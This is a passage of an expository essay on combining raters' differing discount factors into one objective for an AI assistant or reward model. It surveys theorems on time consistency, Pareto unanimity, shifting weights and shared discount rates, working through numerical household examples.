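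Dropping expected utility would not affect Jackson and Yariv's theorems, which contain no lotteries. They also derive weighted sums without it. If people share the same utility function, and the pooled objective discounts that function by some amount at each date and respects unanimity, then the pooled discount function must be a weighted average of the individual ones. A concern for fairness does not entirely remove the need for expected utility. *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber, 2023) shows that, given the paper's other axioms, expected utility follows from a much weaker requirement called statewise dominance, which says roughly that an option that turns out better whatever happens must be better overall.

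One alternative to a weighted sum is to judge each plan by its value to the person who values it least. In Constantine and Patience's household, this puts Constantine in charge of choices between benefits, because he never values a future benefit more than Patience does. The developer could avoid that by rescaling their values so that a permanent benefit is worth the same to both. Ten units today are then worth 5 to Constantine and 2 to Patience, and 12.7 units tomorrow are worth 3.18 to him and 2.03 to her. The lower value is 2 for the 10 units and 2.03 for the 12.7, so the household prefers to wait for the larger benefit. But if both options are delayed by a day, the lower values become 1.6 for the 10 units and 1.59 for the 12.7, so the household now prefers the smaller benefit. This reversal is in the opposite direction from the one under the weighted sum.

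### When raters agree for different reasons

People can support the same option for incompatible reasons, especially when they disagree about what will happen. This is a reason to question the Pareto condition, which seems hard to reject because it applies only when nobody disagrees about which option is better.

Suppose the household assistant can carry out one of two plans. The first is to build a garden if the winter is wet and a garage if it is dry. Alice gets 10 units of benefit from the garden and none from the garage, and Bob gets the reverse. Alice thinks there is an 80% chance of a wet winter, and Bob thinks there is an 80% chance of a dry one, so each expects 8 units from this plan. The second plan is to build a small garden and a small garage, which together give each of them 6 units for certain. Both prefer the first plan.

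An objective that weights Alice and Bob equally and uses a single probability of a wet winter would choose the second plan, whatever that probability is. If it is p, the first plan is worth 10p to Alice and 10(1 − p) to Bob, for a total of 10, while the second plan's total is 12. Alice and Bob both prefer the first plan only because they have different beliefs about the weather, and at least one of them is overconfident.

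The economist Philippe Mongin proved in the 1990s that this conflict is general. As Peitler and Schlag summarise the result, when people's probabilities differ, a pooled objective cannot both satisfy the Pareto condition and maximise expected utility with probabilities of its own. *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (2022) says Mongin traced the problem to "spurious unanimity", in which differences in beliefs and in values cancel each other out. The paper also describes a remedy from a 2004 proposal by Gilboa and colleagues, under which the pooled objective must respect unanimity only when everyone assigns the same probabilities to the relevant events. The choice between the garden and the garage would not meet that condition.

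Mongin's theorem closely parallels the theorems about time. An expected utility adds up values across possible events, weighted by their probabilities, and a discounted return adds up values across dates, weighted by discount factors. In both cases, an objective with a single set of weights cannot in general represent the preferences of people whose weights differ. Jackson and Yariv note the connection but say that neither result can be derived from the other.

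Harsanyi's theorem and Pitis's both require shared probabilities, so Pitis suggests using the agent's probabilities to work out what each rater would prefer. This makes sense if the agent is better informed than the raters. A developer who skips this step may face Mongin's problem even if all the raters are equally patient.

Unanimity can also depend on differences in patience. Suppose Alice wants a garden and has a yearly discount factor of 0.9, while Bob wants an outing and has a discount factor of 0.5. The assistant could provide the garden now and the outing next year, each worth 10 units when it arrives. Or it could provide the outing now and a larger garden, worth 12 units when it arrives, next year. Alice values the first plan at 10 and the second at 10.8, while Bob values them at 5 and 10. They both prefer the second plan only because Alice is willing to wait and Bob is not.

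In *Social discount rate*, Hayashi and Lombardi (2020) propose a weaker condition for such cases called consensus Pareto. It requires the pooled objective to follow a unanimous preference only if everyone would still have that preference with any other member's discount factor. The exchange between Alice and Bob fails this test, because with Bob's discount factor the larger garden would be worth only 6 to Alice.

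The case for ignoring unanimity is weaker here than in the garden and garage example, because Alice and Bob can both be satisfied with the exchange without either being wrong about anything. Alice gets a larger garden for a delay she does not much mind, and Bob gets his outing when he most wants it. An assistant that refused would leave both worse off by their own standards. Hayashi and Lombardi reply that beliefs can be as hard to call wrong as discount rates, since we can judge whether someone made a bad bet but not whether their probabilities were mistaken. This does not show that the two cases are alike in practice, since the household will know next spring what the winter was like, but nothing that happens will show that Bob should have been more patient.

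Hayashi and Lombardi prove that under consensus Pareto, the pooled objective can average what people want but must still take its discount factor from one of them. If people want the same things and differ only in patience, judging Alice's benefits with Bob's discount factor gives Bob's own valuation. Consensus Pareto is then identical to ordinary unanimity, so the proposal that ruled out the compromise factor of 0.65 still rules it out.

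### Whether raters' patience should count

The theorems about differences in patience apply only if raters have different discount factors, which is likely. Pakhnin cites a survey of 80,000 people in 76 countries, in which differences between people in the same country accounted for 86.5% of the variation in patience. Recruiting raters from a single country would therefore not make them equally patient.

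A developer could instead decide that these differences should not influence the system. Hayashi and Lombardi point out that patience depends partly on upbringing, education and income, which people do not choose, and they find it strange for society to base its decisions on such inequalities. Some of the measured differences also seem too large to reflect only how much people care about the future. In another study that Pakhnin cites, of about 7,000 students in 53 countries, the median annual discount rate was 14% in Australia and 1,567% in Bosnia and Herzegovina. If a rater chooses a small payment today because they need it for rent, a reward model should not be trained to treat that choice as evidence that they care little about what happens to their household in five years.

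But upbringing and income also influence what people want, and few would ignore someone's wish for a garden just because they grew up with one. Some differences in discounting reflect real differences in people's interests. Jackson and Yariv cite an estimate from Canadian data that the wife of a 65-year-old man can expect to live about 50% longer than he will. If he gives less weight to benefits 20 years away because he is unlikely to live that long, using her discount factor for both would misrepresent what he stands to gain.

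Pitis raises the possibility of replacing the raters' time preferences with an "objective" one, much as the agent's probabilities can replace their beliefs. Everyone would then have the same discount factor, which would resolve the impossibility. Pitis leaves open whether such a preference exists. Without one, whoever assigns the raters a discount factor also decides how much their future matters.

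## Weights that shift as time passes

A developer can keep each rater's own discount factor and change the raters' weights over time, instead of assigning everyone the same discount factor. Millner and Heal proved that a weighted sum is then time consistent only if the developer multiplies each rater's weight by that rater's discount factor at every step. Impatient raters therefore lose influence as time passes, and the main dispute about the rule is whether this is fair to them.

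### Deriving the rule

Millner and Heal consider infinite streams of shared consumption and people who discount exponentially. Let rater i have weight wᵢ today and w′ᵢ tomorrow. Two plans both begin with outcome a today, then one continues with c and the other with c′.

1. Rater i values the first plan at Uᵢ(a) + δᵢVᵢ(c). Here Uᵢ(a) is the benefit of a, and Vᵢ(c) is what c will be worth to the rater tomorrow. The pooled value today is therefore Σ wᵢUᵢ(a) + Σ wᵢδᵢVᵢ(c).
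2. Both plans begin with a, so the first sum cancels out. Today's ranking depends only on Σ wᵢδᵢVᵢ.
3. Tomorrow's ranking depends on Σ w′ᵢVᵢ.
4. Time consistency requires these two sums to rank every pair of continuations in the same way, so w′ᵢ must be proportional to wᵢδᵢ.

Repeating this for τ steps, and rescaling the weights so that they add up to 1, gives

wᵢ(τ) = wᵢ(0) · δᵢ^τ / Σⱼ wⱼ(0) · δⱼ^τ

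They also show that the pooled objective is time invariant only if the weights never change. If at least two raters with different discount factors have nonzero weight, the objective can therefore be time consistent or time invariant, but not both.

Constantine and Patience have daily discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8. On Monday, their household gave them equal weights and planned to turn down 10 units on Tuesday to collect 15 on Wednesday. By Tuesday, Constantine's weight had fallen to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and Patience's to 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, which become 0.385 and 0.615 when rescaled to add up to 1.

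| Tuesday's options | Constantine | Patience | Pooled, equal weights | Pooled, shifted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units today | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 15 units tomorrow | 7.5 | 12 | 9.75 | 10.27 |

The household abandons its plan to wait if the weights are equal, but keeps to it if they shift. The two options were worth 6.5 and 6.675 on Monday, and dividing both by 0.65 gives Tuesday's values of 10 and 10.27. Shifting the weights only rescales Monday's values for the remaining options, so it cannot change their ranking.

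Patience's weight after any number of days equals her share of the original pooled discount function at that delay, so it reaches 99% after ten days. Monday's plan for the tenth day already reflected her preferences almost entirely, and the shifting weights make the household carry out that plan.

However, the household no longer gives the same answer to the same question. Offered 10 units now or 15 tomorrow, it takes the 10 on Monday but waits on Tuesday, although neither person has changed. A developer who asked a deployed system the same test question every month would see its answers become more patient and might suspect a fault. A system with fixed weights would give the same answer every month, even if it kept abandoning its plans.

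The rule also works only if raters keep to their own plans. Pakhnin gives a more general version, which replaces δᵢ^τ with the value of the rater's discount function at that delay. This version allows a rater to discount next year more steeply than later years, as long as "next year" means one particular calendar year. It does not cover a present-biased rater whose extra impatience restarts each day, and no choice of weights can make up for that. This restriction is serious because fewer than half of Halevy's students were time consistent.

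### The same rule in reinforcement learning

Pitis derives the same update for an agent that moves between states. The impossibility proof calculated today's pooled difference between two policies in two ways, using the same weights before and after the agent's action. If the weights can change to w′₁ and w′₂ after the action, the two equations at the end of the proof become

w₁γ₁ = w′₁γ_Σ and w₂γ₂ = w′₂γ_Σ

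The raters' discount factors can now differ. Dividing one equation by the other gives w′₂/w′₁ = w₂γ₂ / (w₁γ₁), so each rater's new weight is proportional to their old weight times their discount factor. Unlike Millner and Heal's proof, this one does not require a shared consumption stream.

The update stops the endless postponement in Pitis's example of work and play. Both objectives start with a weight of 1, and the agent plays on the first day. The weights then become 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. A second day of play would be worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and a day of work would be worth 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so the agent works. A day later, play would be worth 0.125 and work 0.243. The value of work relative to play grows by a factor of 1.8 every day, so the agent keeps working, as it planned on the first day.

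As the weights shift, the pooled reward for the same action changes from day to day, so it is not Markov unless the developer adds the current weights to the agent's state.

When every discount factor is constant, the weights depend only on how many steps have passed. Pitis also allows a discount factor to vary with the state and action, so the weights can also depend on the agent's path. Suppose Bob cares about the house only while he lives in it. His discount factor is 0.8 in a year when he has a permanent job nearby and 0.5 in a year when he is on a short contract and may have to leave. Alice's is always 0.9, and the two start with equal weights.

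| Bob's last two years | Bob's product | Alice's product | Bob's weight now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent job in both | 0.64 | 0.81 | 44% |
| Short contract in one | 0.40 | 0.81 | 33% |
| Short contract in both | 0.25 | 0.81 | 24% |

Even if Bob has the same permanent job today in all three cases, the assistant must give him a different weight in each. One uncertain year permanently lowers his influence relative to Alice's.

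Neither Millner and Heal nor Pitis trained a reward model with shifting weights. To do so, a developer would need a separate reward estimate and discount factor for each rater or group, rather than one model fitted to everyone's labels. Errors in the discount factors also compound over time. If the developer estimates Constantine's at 0.55 when it is actually 0.5, his weight relative to Patience's will be 2.6 times too large after ten days.

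### What the rule leaves open

Pitis's equations determine the ratio between the new weights but not their size. The equations still hold if both new weights are doubled and the pooled discount factor γ_Σ is halved. Pitis mentions several ways to choose γ_Σ, including setting it to the highest individual discount factor or making the weights add up to 1 at each step. In the example of work and play, Pitis sets γ_Σ to 1. The table applies these choices to Constantine and Patience on Tuesday.

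| Choice | γ_Σ | Constantine's weight | Patience's weight | Pooled value, on Tuesday, of 10 units that day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights add up to 1 | 0.65 | 0.385 | 0.615 | 10 |
| Highest individual discount factor | 0.8 | 0.313 | 0.5 | 8.125 |
| No pooled discounting | 1 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 6.5 |

All three choices rank Tuesday's options the same way. They also give the same result for Monday, because multiplying the last column by γ_Σ always gives 6.5. They differ only in how much a benefit on Tuesday is worth in Tuesday's terms.

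That makes no difference to an agent deciding what to do next, but it matters to anyone who compares or adds up valuations made at different dates or after different histories. For instance, a developer who wanted to give Monday's household and Tuesday's household equal consideration would have to decide whether 10 units on Tuesday count as 10 or as 6.5. The raters' rankings of plans do not settle this, because all three choices fit them. Pitis therefore calls it a normative question, leaves it unanswered, and warns researchers not to accept a solution just because it seems to work.

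### The patient take over

By the tenth day Constantine has 1% of the weight, although the household's decisions still affect him as much as they did on Monday. If he and Patience divide a daily income with logarithmic utility, as in the earlier example, his share falls from half on Monday to 38% on Tuesday and to less than 1% ten days after the start.

Pakhnin describes a 1982 result by Bewley about economies in which people differ in patience and consume separately. In every Pareto-optimal allocation, meaning one in which nobody can gain without someone else losing, only the most patient people still consume anything in the long run. This happens even if the differences in patience are tiny.

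How soon this happens depends on the ratio between the discount factors. For two raters who start with equal weights, the rule gives these times:

| Yearly discount factors | Patient rater reaches 90% | Patient rater reaches 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.9 | 3.7 years | 7.8 years |
| 0.9 and 0.95 | 41 years | 85 years |
| 0.94 and 0.95 | 208 years | 434 years |

The takeover will hardly matter within the life of any AI system if the raters are nearly equally patient, but with Alice and Bob's discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, it would be almost complete within the lifetime of the household's boiler.

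Fixed weights only partly avoid the problem. Patience still has 99% of the influence over the tenth day when the household plans on Monday. But with fixed weights, Constantine gets his half back when that day arrives and uses it to overturn the plan.

As a compromise, a developer could set a minimum weight for every rater, which would protect impatient raters but cause occasional reversals of plans. Pakhnin describes a similar limit in a 1980 model by Becker, where people cannot borrow against future income. The less patient keep consuming at least part of their wages, but the outcome is not Pareto-optimal. With a minimum of 10%, Constantine's weight would stop falling on the fifth day, and the weights would stay fixed at 10% and 90%. Some reversals would then return. For example, the household would plan to turn down 10 units tomorrow for 12.9 the day after, but when tomorrow came it would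 take the 10. This would happen only when the later benefit was between about 12.8 and 13 units, compared with 14.6 to 15.4 under equal fixed weights.

### Lifetime utility and the twins

Millner and Heal defend shifting weights by pointing out that the weights shift on only one measure of well-being. A forward-looking measure counts only future benefits, discounted from today. A lifetime measure also counts benefits already received and discounts everything from the starting date. On day τ, Constantine's lifetime utility is what he has accumulated so far plus 0.5^τ times the forward-looking value of his future.

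The accumulated part is the same whatever the household does next, so it doesn't affect any comparison. Constant weights on lifetime utility therefore produce the same ranking as shifting weights on forward-looking utility. Suppose the two people count equally on both days. On Tuesday, taking 10 units at once adds 5 to Constantine's lifetime utility and 8 to Patience's, a total of 13. Waiting for 15 adds 3.75 and 9.6, a total of 13.35. These totals are the same as Monday's.

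Conversely, if the household keeps constant weights on forward-looking utility, Constantine's weight in lifetime terms grows by a factor of 1.6 a day relative to Patience's, and is about 110 times hers after ten days. Each rule treats them equally on one measure and very unequally on the other. We cannot tell from their choices which measure is right, because someone who discounts exponentially ranks future plans the same way on both.

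To show why the lifetime measure is attractive, Millner and Heal imagine identical twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit a fortune on their 60th birthday from a cousin they never met. Ada is impatient and Bertha is patient. A planner gives each twin half. If the planner is time consistent, the split is final, and each twin spends her share as she likes.

A time-invariant planner who returns ten years later finds that Ada has spent most of her money on wild living, while Bertha has saved. The planner cannot change the past, and apart from their money the twins are in the same position as before, only older. The planner therefore gives some of Bertha's savings to Ada so that they have equal amounts again. Millner and Heal expect most people to find this unfair to Bertha, and to think that Ada should take responsibility for what she has spent.

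The case is persuasive about money, but it applies less directly to an assistant whose decisions affect everyone at once. Ada enjoyed things that Bertha went without, while Constantine and Patience receive the same benefits every day. Constantine has already had influence, though, because Monday's plan gave his impatience full weight in the choices about the first day. Restoring his weight each morning would repeat that advantage, which is why the agent in Pitis's example ends up playing forever. This is a reason to hold Constantine to Monday's plan even though he has not consumed more than his share.

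The lifetime measure is awkward too, because it counts a benefit Constantine enjoys on the tenth day as about a thousandth of the same benefit on Monday. That was his view on Monday, but he no longer holds it on the tenth day, and it is unclear why his earlier view should decide how well his life has gone.

The starting date also has to be morally significant. Millner and Heal suggest that people see the day an inheritance arrives as the natural point from which to add up what each twin has received. The day a software assistant is installed has less moral significance. Two identical couples who bought the same assistant five years apart would get different advice about the same decision today, only because one couple's weights had been shifting for longer. Millner and Heal also limit their argument to a fixed group of people, which leaves open whether the first group of raters should control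 a system that later groups will use.

### Efficient sharing and evidence from households

In Millner and Heal's proof, the weights follow from a demand for consistency. Alcalá (2018), in *On the time consistency of collective preferences*, shows that they can also arise when a group simply shares its resources efficiently. In the model, people with different constant discount factors pool their capital, and decide in each period how much to save and how to divide the rest. Alcalá lets their weights vary over time and looks for Pareto-optimal plans. The conditions for the best plan include

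wᵢδᵢ = μw′ᵢ

where μ is the same for everyone. This has the same form as Pitis's equation, with μ in place of γ_Σ. Because Alcalá's weights always add up to 1, μ is the average of the members' discount factors under the current weights, and it rises towards the highest of them.

Today's plan already weights a unit of tomorrow's utility for person i by wᵢδᵢ, so dividing tomorrow's resources in any other proportions would depart from the efficient plan. For a family of common utility functions, Alcalá proves that the resulting group preferences are time consistent but neither stationary nor time invariant. The model assumes that people live forever and that everyone always receives something, although the shares of the less patient shrink towards zero.

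It is harder to say whether real groups behave this way. In *Consume Now or Later?*, Adams-Prassl, Cherchye and colleagues (2014) used data on individual households' consumption to study whether apparent inconsistencies come from people whose own preferences are unstable, or from people with stable but differing preferences who renegotiate with each other. They used a revealed preference method, which checks whether a theory rationalises a household's choices, meaning that preferences of the kind the theory assumes could have led to them.

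According to Millner and Heal, the data strongly rejected a model in which household members share one discount factor and the weights are constant. Allowing members to differ in patience changed the result substantially. Another version of the study, also titled *Consume now or later?*, reports that limited differences within households were enough to rationalise the choices of 98.4% of the sample.

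Adams-Prassl and colleagues treat these differences in patience as a source of time inconsistency in households. Millner and Heal draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same result. They point out that the successful model is a weighted sum whose weights shift according to their rule, so the households' choices fit a time-consistent objective. The two groups disagree partly over definitions, because Adams-Prassl and colleagues count a household as time consistent only if its preferences are also stationary and time invariant.

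The 98.4% figure is weaker support for shifting weights than it seems. The data cover each household for only a short time, and a flexible model can easily fit a few observations. A high success rate therefore shows only that the households could have been following the rule. Couples can also talk, bargain and remember what they agreed, which raters who label answers separately cannot do.

### Weights that follow accurate predictions

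Weights can also shift because people disagree about what will happen. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers two principals, meaning people or organisations on whose behalf a system acts, who have different goals and different beliefs about the world. They want a policy that is Pareto-optimal when each judges it by their own beliefs. Critch proves that such a policy must, at every step, maximise a sum in which principal j's expected utility has the weight

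wⱼ · Pⱼ(observations so far, given the actions taken)

Pⱼ is the probability that principal j assigned to what the system has observed. The principal who predicted the observations better gains weight, which gives their goals, as well as their forecasts, more influence over the system.

In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot halves the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer the second policy, which is in effect a bet on the cake's color.

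A robot with fixed weights cannot settle this bet. If Alice's weight is between one third and two thirds, the robot halves the cake whatever its colour, and if her weight is higher, it always gives her the whole cake. Under Critch's rule, equal weights become 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob when the cake looks red. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 27, while halving it scores 20.

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, explain the rule with an imaginary coin. One side means that the world works as Alice believes and that her goals count, and the other means the same for Bob. An agent that never sees the coin but updates by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in will give each side a probability equal to that principal's weight. Desai and colleagues also built a simple agent of this kind and observed it settling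 such bets in a small environment.

The two kinds of shift can be combined, because Critch's theorem places no restriction on how the principals value events over time. If each principal also has their own discount factor, the weight on their forward-looking value after τ steps is proportional to

wⱼ · γⱼ^τ · Pⱼ(observations so far, given the actions taken)

Suppose Constantine gave a probability of 80% to what happened on Monday, while Patience gave it 50%. They start with equal weights, so his product is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2 and hers is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2. His better forecast offsets his impatience, so their weights are still equal on Tuesday.

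Alice and Bob each accept the shift in their weights because each believes that the evidence will favour them and raise their own weight. Constantine knows on Monday that his weight will fall because he is impatient, and he can accept this only because he cares so little about later days.

The cake policy has the same weakness as the plan to build a garden after a wet winter and a garage after a dry one. If the same probability of a red tint is used for both Alice and Bob, the policy gives them 30 units in total, whatever that probability is, while halving the cake gives them 40. Pitis objects that such bargains are bad for the group when the agent is better informed than the people it serves.

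Critch assumes that the principals already know each other's beliefs and still disagree, but accepts that this is unrealistic if Bob has seen evidence that Alice has not, because Alice would then want to learn from Bob rather than bet against him. The principals may also have a reason to misreport their beliefs. The theorem doesn't determine the starting weights, and a policy that ignores one principal can still be Pareto-optimal.

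The argument for settling such bets is that two companies or countries might otherwise build competing systems, so a shared system has to offer terms that both find attractive in advance. That concern is reasonable for owners negotiating a contract, but raters paid to compare answers have made no such agreement. If one rater predicts the weather better than the others, the developer can use that rater's forecasts for everyone without giving the rater more say over whether the household builds a garden.

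## Settling on one shared discount factor

With shifting weights, the household keeps to its plans, but Constantine's influence falls to 1% within ten days. A developer who finds that unacceptable can instead give the pooled objective one fixed discount factor, which makes it time consistent, time invariant and stationary. By the impossibility theorems, such an objective must overrule some preferences that every rater shares, unless it copies a single rater.

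Hayashi and Lombardi have another reason to want a constant factor. If the objective may change from day to day, a group can achieve consistency just by adopting any ranking on the first day and committing to it. Economists have proposed several ways to choose a shared factor, or something close to one, and each involves a different tradeoff.

### Asking future people as well

In Feng and Ke's *Social Discounting and Intergenerational Pareto* (2018), the objective has to follow a preference only if everyone alive now and everyone who will live later shares it. Each person in the model lives for one period, cares about what happens afterwards, and has a descendant with the same tastes and discount function. Even if everyone today wanted to ruin the environment for their own benefit, the objective could favor protecting it if people later on would disagree with them. In a household, the descendants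 can be Constantine's and Patience's own future selves.

With this condition, the household can keep the compromise factor of 0.65. The proposal that counted against it adds 42 units today, removes 130 tomorrow and adds 100 the day after, and both people value that proposal at +2 today. Tomorrow, when the 42 units are in the past, Constantine will value the rest at −130 + 50 = −80, and Patience at −130 + 80 = −50. Since their future selves object, the household can turn the proposal down.

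Feng and Ke prove exactly which shared factors meet the condition while giving every present and future person some weight. Over any finite horizon of at least three periods, the answer for Constantine and Patience, with factors of 0.5 and 0.8, depends on their tastes:

- If they value outcomes alike, the shared factor must be above 0.5.
- If their utility functions are linearly independent, it must be above 0.8. For two people, this means that neither function is a rescaled version of the other. In a larger group, nobody's function can be a weighted combination of other people's.

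The reason lies in who values a benefit that arrives tomorrow. By Harsanyi's reasoning, the objective is a weighted sum over everyone, present and future. Today's people discount tomorrow's benefit, but tomorrow's people do not. Suppose today's weights are w_C for Constantine and w_P for Patience, adding up to 1, and tomorrow's selves have a total weight of v. If both value outcomes alike, the shared factor is

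δ = 0.5w_C + 0.8w_P + v

The first two terms add up to at least 0.5 and v is positive, so δ is above 0.5. For example, δ could be 0.65 if Constantine has a weight of 0.8 today and Patience 0.2. Their terms add up to 0.56, and tomorrow's selves contribute the remaining 0.09.

If they want different things, the objective has to strike the same balance between their wants at every date. The equation must then hold for each person separately:

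δwᵢ = δᵢwᵢ + vᵢ

Here vᵢ is the weight of that person's self tomorrow. It is positive, so δ must exceed both 0.5 and 0.8. Suppose a garden matters only to Patience, and she can have one worth 10 units today or a better one worth 13 tomorrow. She prefers to wait, since 0.8 × 13 = 10.4. Her self tomorrow also prefers the better garden, and Constantine does not care either way. Under a shared factor of 0.65, the better garden is worth only 8.45 today, so the garden worth 10 is chosen although nobody prefers it.

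Even a slight difference in tastes raises the lower threshold to 0.8. To find the threshold for a larger group, the developer can sort people by taste, find the least patient person of each type, and take the highest of those people's discount factors. If Alice (0.9) and a third owner (0.6) want a garden and Bob (0.5) wants a garage, the threshold is 0.6.

The "some weight" that everyone gets can also be tiny. Suppose everyone in the household values outcomes alike and the household uses a shared discount factor of 0.65. Today's Patience gives a benefit 100 days away a weight of 0.8¹⁰⁰, but the pooled objective can give it only 0.65¹⁰⁰ in total. Her weight in the pooled objective therefore cannot exceed (0.65/0.8)¹⁰⁰, which is less than a billionth. Over an infinite horizon, no positive weight is small enough, and the threshold for the shared factor rises to 0.8 even for people with identical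 tastes.

A factor above the highest in the group avoids this problem but makes the assistant more patient than any of its owners. At 0.85, the household would turn down 10 units today for 12.2 tomorrow. Those 12.2 units are worth 9.76 today to Patience and 6.1 to Constantine, so both want the 10 units now, and only their future selves support the decision. The theorem also doesn't determine how far above the threshold to go, since 0.81 and 0.999 both qualify.

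Still, this approach works for raters whose present bias restarts each day, whereas shifting weights do not. Feng and Ke's thresholds depend only on how people discount in the long run. A quasi-hyperbolic rater with β = 0.7 and δ = 0.95 therefore counts as having a discount factor of 0.95, and the extra impatience about today, represented by β, does not affect the thresholds.

### Choosing the median

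Hayashi and Lombardi's consensus Pareto condition requires the objective to take its discount factor from one of the raters. They add two requirements to decide which one. Anonymity means the result does not depend on who holds which preferences, and continuity means a small error in measuring someone's preferences cannot change the result much.

Together these require equal weights on what people want and a rule called a generalised median for the discount factor. For n raters, the developer chooses in advance how many zeros and ones to add to the list of their factors, with n − 1 additions in all, and then takes the middle number. Suppose five raters have factors of 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95:

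| Numbers added | Shared factor | Whose factor it is |
|---|---|---|
| Four zeros | 0.5 | The least patient rater's |
| Two zeros and two ones | 0.8 | The median rater's |
| One zero and three ones | 0.9 | The second most patient rater's |
| Four ones | 0.95 | The most patient rater's |

The ordinary median is hard to manipulate. If the most patient rater claims a factor of 0.999, the median stays at 0.8, but the same claim could dominate a weighted sum. Hayashi and Lombardi also cite a result that, under some assumptions, the median factor beats any other in a majority vote and no group of voters can gain by lying. Voting on a single number avoids the cycles that arise when people vote on whole plans.

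A shared discount factor can still lead the assistant to reject a plan that everyone prefers. Suppose Alice cares only about a garden and Bob only about an outing. The first plan provides the garden now and the outing next year, each worth 10 units on arrival. The second provides a short outing worth 7 now and a larger garden worth 12 next year. Alice, with a discount factor of 0.9, prefers the second plan by 10.8 to 10, and Bob, with a factor of 0.5, prefers it by 7 to 5. But if the developer weights them equally and applies Bob's factor to both, the first plan scores 15 and the second 13. With Alice's factor, the scores are 19 and 17.8. The assistant therefore chooses the first plan whichever factor the developer picks.

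### Cautious rules for conflicting experts

A developer might hesitate to pick any single factor. Chambers and Echenique (2018), in *On Multiple Discount Rates*, consider a decision maker whose advisers agree on the benefits of each plan but discount them at different rates. They derive three rules that keep all the rates in play:

- The utilitarian rule takes a weighted average of the advisers' valuations.
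- The maxmin rule judges each plan by the lowest valuation.
- The multi-utilitarian rule starts from a set of acceptable weightings and judges each plan by the weighting that makes it look worst.

The last two rules first multiply each valuation by 1 − δ, as in the earlier worst-case example. If Constantine and Patience are the advisers and all three rules use this scale, the choice between 10 units today and 15 tomorrow looks like this:

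| Valuation or rule | 10 today | 15 tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| Constantine (0.5) | 5 | 3.75 |
| Patience (0.8) | 2 | 2.4 |
| Utilitarian, equal weights | 3.5 | 3.08 |
| Multi-utilitarian, 20% to 80% for Constantine | 2.6 | 2.67 |
| Maxmin | 2 | 2.4 |

Only the utilitarian rule results in taking the 10 units. The two cautious rules result in waiting, because the adviser who thinks furthest ahead places less value on a single benefit than the other advisers do.

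All three rules respect unanimous advice. Mapping Ignorance's *How to choose a discount rate for long term public policies* presents the choice between the utilitarian and maxmin rules as a question of fairness between generations. The utilitarian rule depends only on gains and losses, while under maxmin, how well off each generation is to begin with can also matter. Suppose Constantine and Patience apply their discount factors to generations instead of days, and advise a government that could take 4 units from today's generation, which has 14, to give every later generation 2 more. If later generations have 4 units each, the transfer raises the lowest valuation from 6 to 6.8, so it passes under maxmin. If they have 1,004 each, it lowers the lowest valuation from 509 to 508, so it fails.

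A drawback of maxmin is that adding the same benefit to two plans can change their ranking. In an example from Chambers and Echenique, the advisers' discount factors are 0.2 and 0.8. Maxmin ranks one unit tomorrow above two units the day after, by 0.16 to 0.064. If both plans also bring 5 units today, the second plan ranks higher, by 1.256 to 1.16, because the patient adviser's valuation is now the lower one for both plans and so determines the ranking.

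Mononen (2024), in *Dynamically Consistent Intergenerational Welfare*, points out that all of these rules are dynamically inconsistent in general, and offers a version of maxmin that is not. It applies the worst case one step at a time:

V(today onwards) = min over δ of [(1 − δ) · today's benefit + δ · V(tomorrow onwards)]

If δ can be anything from 0.5 to 0.8, the formula uses 0.5 when the future looks better than today and 0.8 when it looks worse, so it always puts as much weight as the range allows on whichever is worse. Plans made this way don't need to be revised later, because the whole future enters today's value as a single number, and improving that number tomorrow can never lower today's value.

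But Mononen's rule guarantees agreement with unanimous preferences only when one plan is at least as good as another at every date. Constantine and Patience both preferred the proposal of +42, −130 and +100 units to doing nothing, yet Mononen's formula gives it −35.6, compared with 0 for doing nothing. Mononen also leaves open how the range of δ should depend on people's own discount factors. *Dynamic choices, temporal invariance and variational discounting* (Dong-Xuan and Bich, 2024) presents another cautious rule, variational discounting, which lets the decision maker trust some rates more than others but is time inconsistent too.

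### Planners who may change their minds

The proposals so far take each person's view of discounting as fixed. Millner (2020), in *Nondogmatic Social Discounting*, asks what happens if planners accept that their view might change. An earlier version, *Non-paternalistic social discounting*, has a simple example with two planners. Each values the future partly as their own successor would and partly as the other planner's successor would. If Constantine gives the two views equal weight, his valuation is

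V_C(today) = today's benefit + 0.5 × [½V_C(tomorrow) + ½V_P(tomorrow)]

Patience's is the same with 0.8 in place of 0.5. Suppose they value the benefits themselves alike. A unit of benefit is worth the following to each of them at different delays:

| Planner | Tomorrow | In two days | In three days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constantine | 0.5 | 0.325 | 0.211 |
| Patience | 0.8 | 0.52 | 0.338 |

After the first day, both multiply by 0.65 for each further day. Each step into the future mixes their views again, so the differences fade. Millner proves that planners with any mixture of views reach the same long-run discount rate if each gives some weight to the others' views. With equal weights, the long-run factor is the average of the two. If each gives their own view 90% of the weight, the factor is about 0.73, and it approaches Patience's 0.8 as that share approaches 100%.

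Planners can disagree much less about policy if they allow that their own views might change. In *Nondogmatic Climate Policy* (2022), the range of carbon costs that planners recommend is a fifth as wide when they allow for a change of view once every 40 years.

The planners agree only about the distant future. Constantine still halves the value of tomorrow's benefits, and his factor then rises from 0.5 to 0.65, which is a form of present bias. He would take 10 units now over 17 tomorrow, which he values at 8.5. If both were delayed by a day, he would prefer the 17, which he would value at 5.53, to the 10, which he would value at 5. An assistant that replanned every day with his valuation would therefore abandon some of its plans. Millner's result is more useful for choosing a long-run discount factor than for running an agent from day to day. It also assumes that planners are willing to doubt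 their own judgement, and many raters may not be.

### Averaging dates

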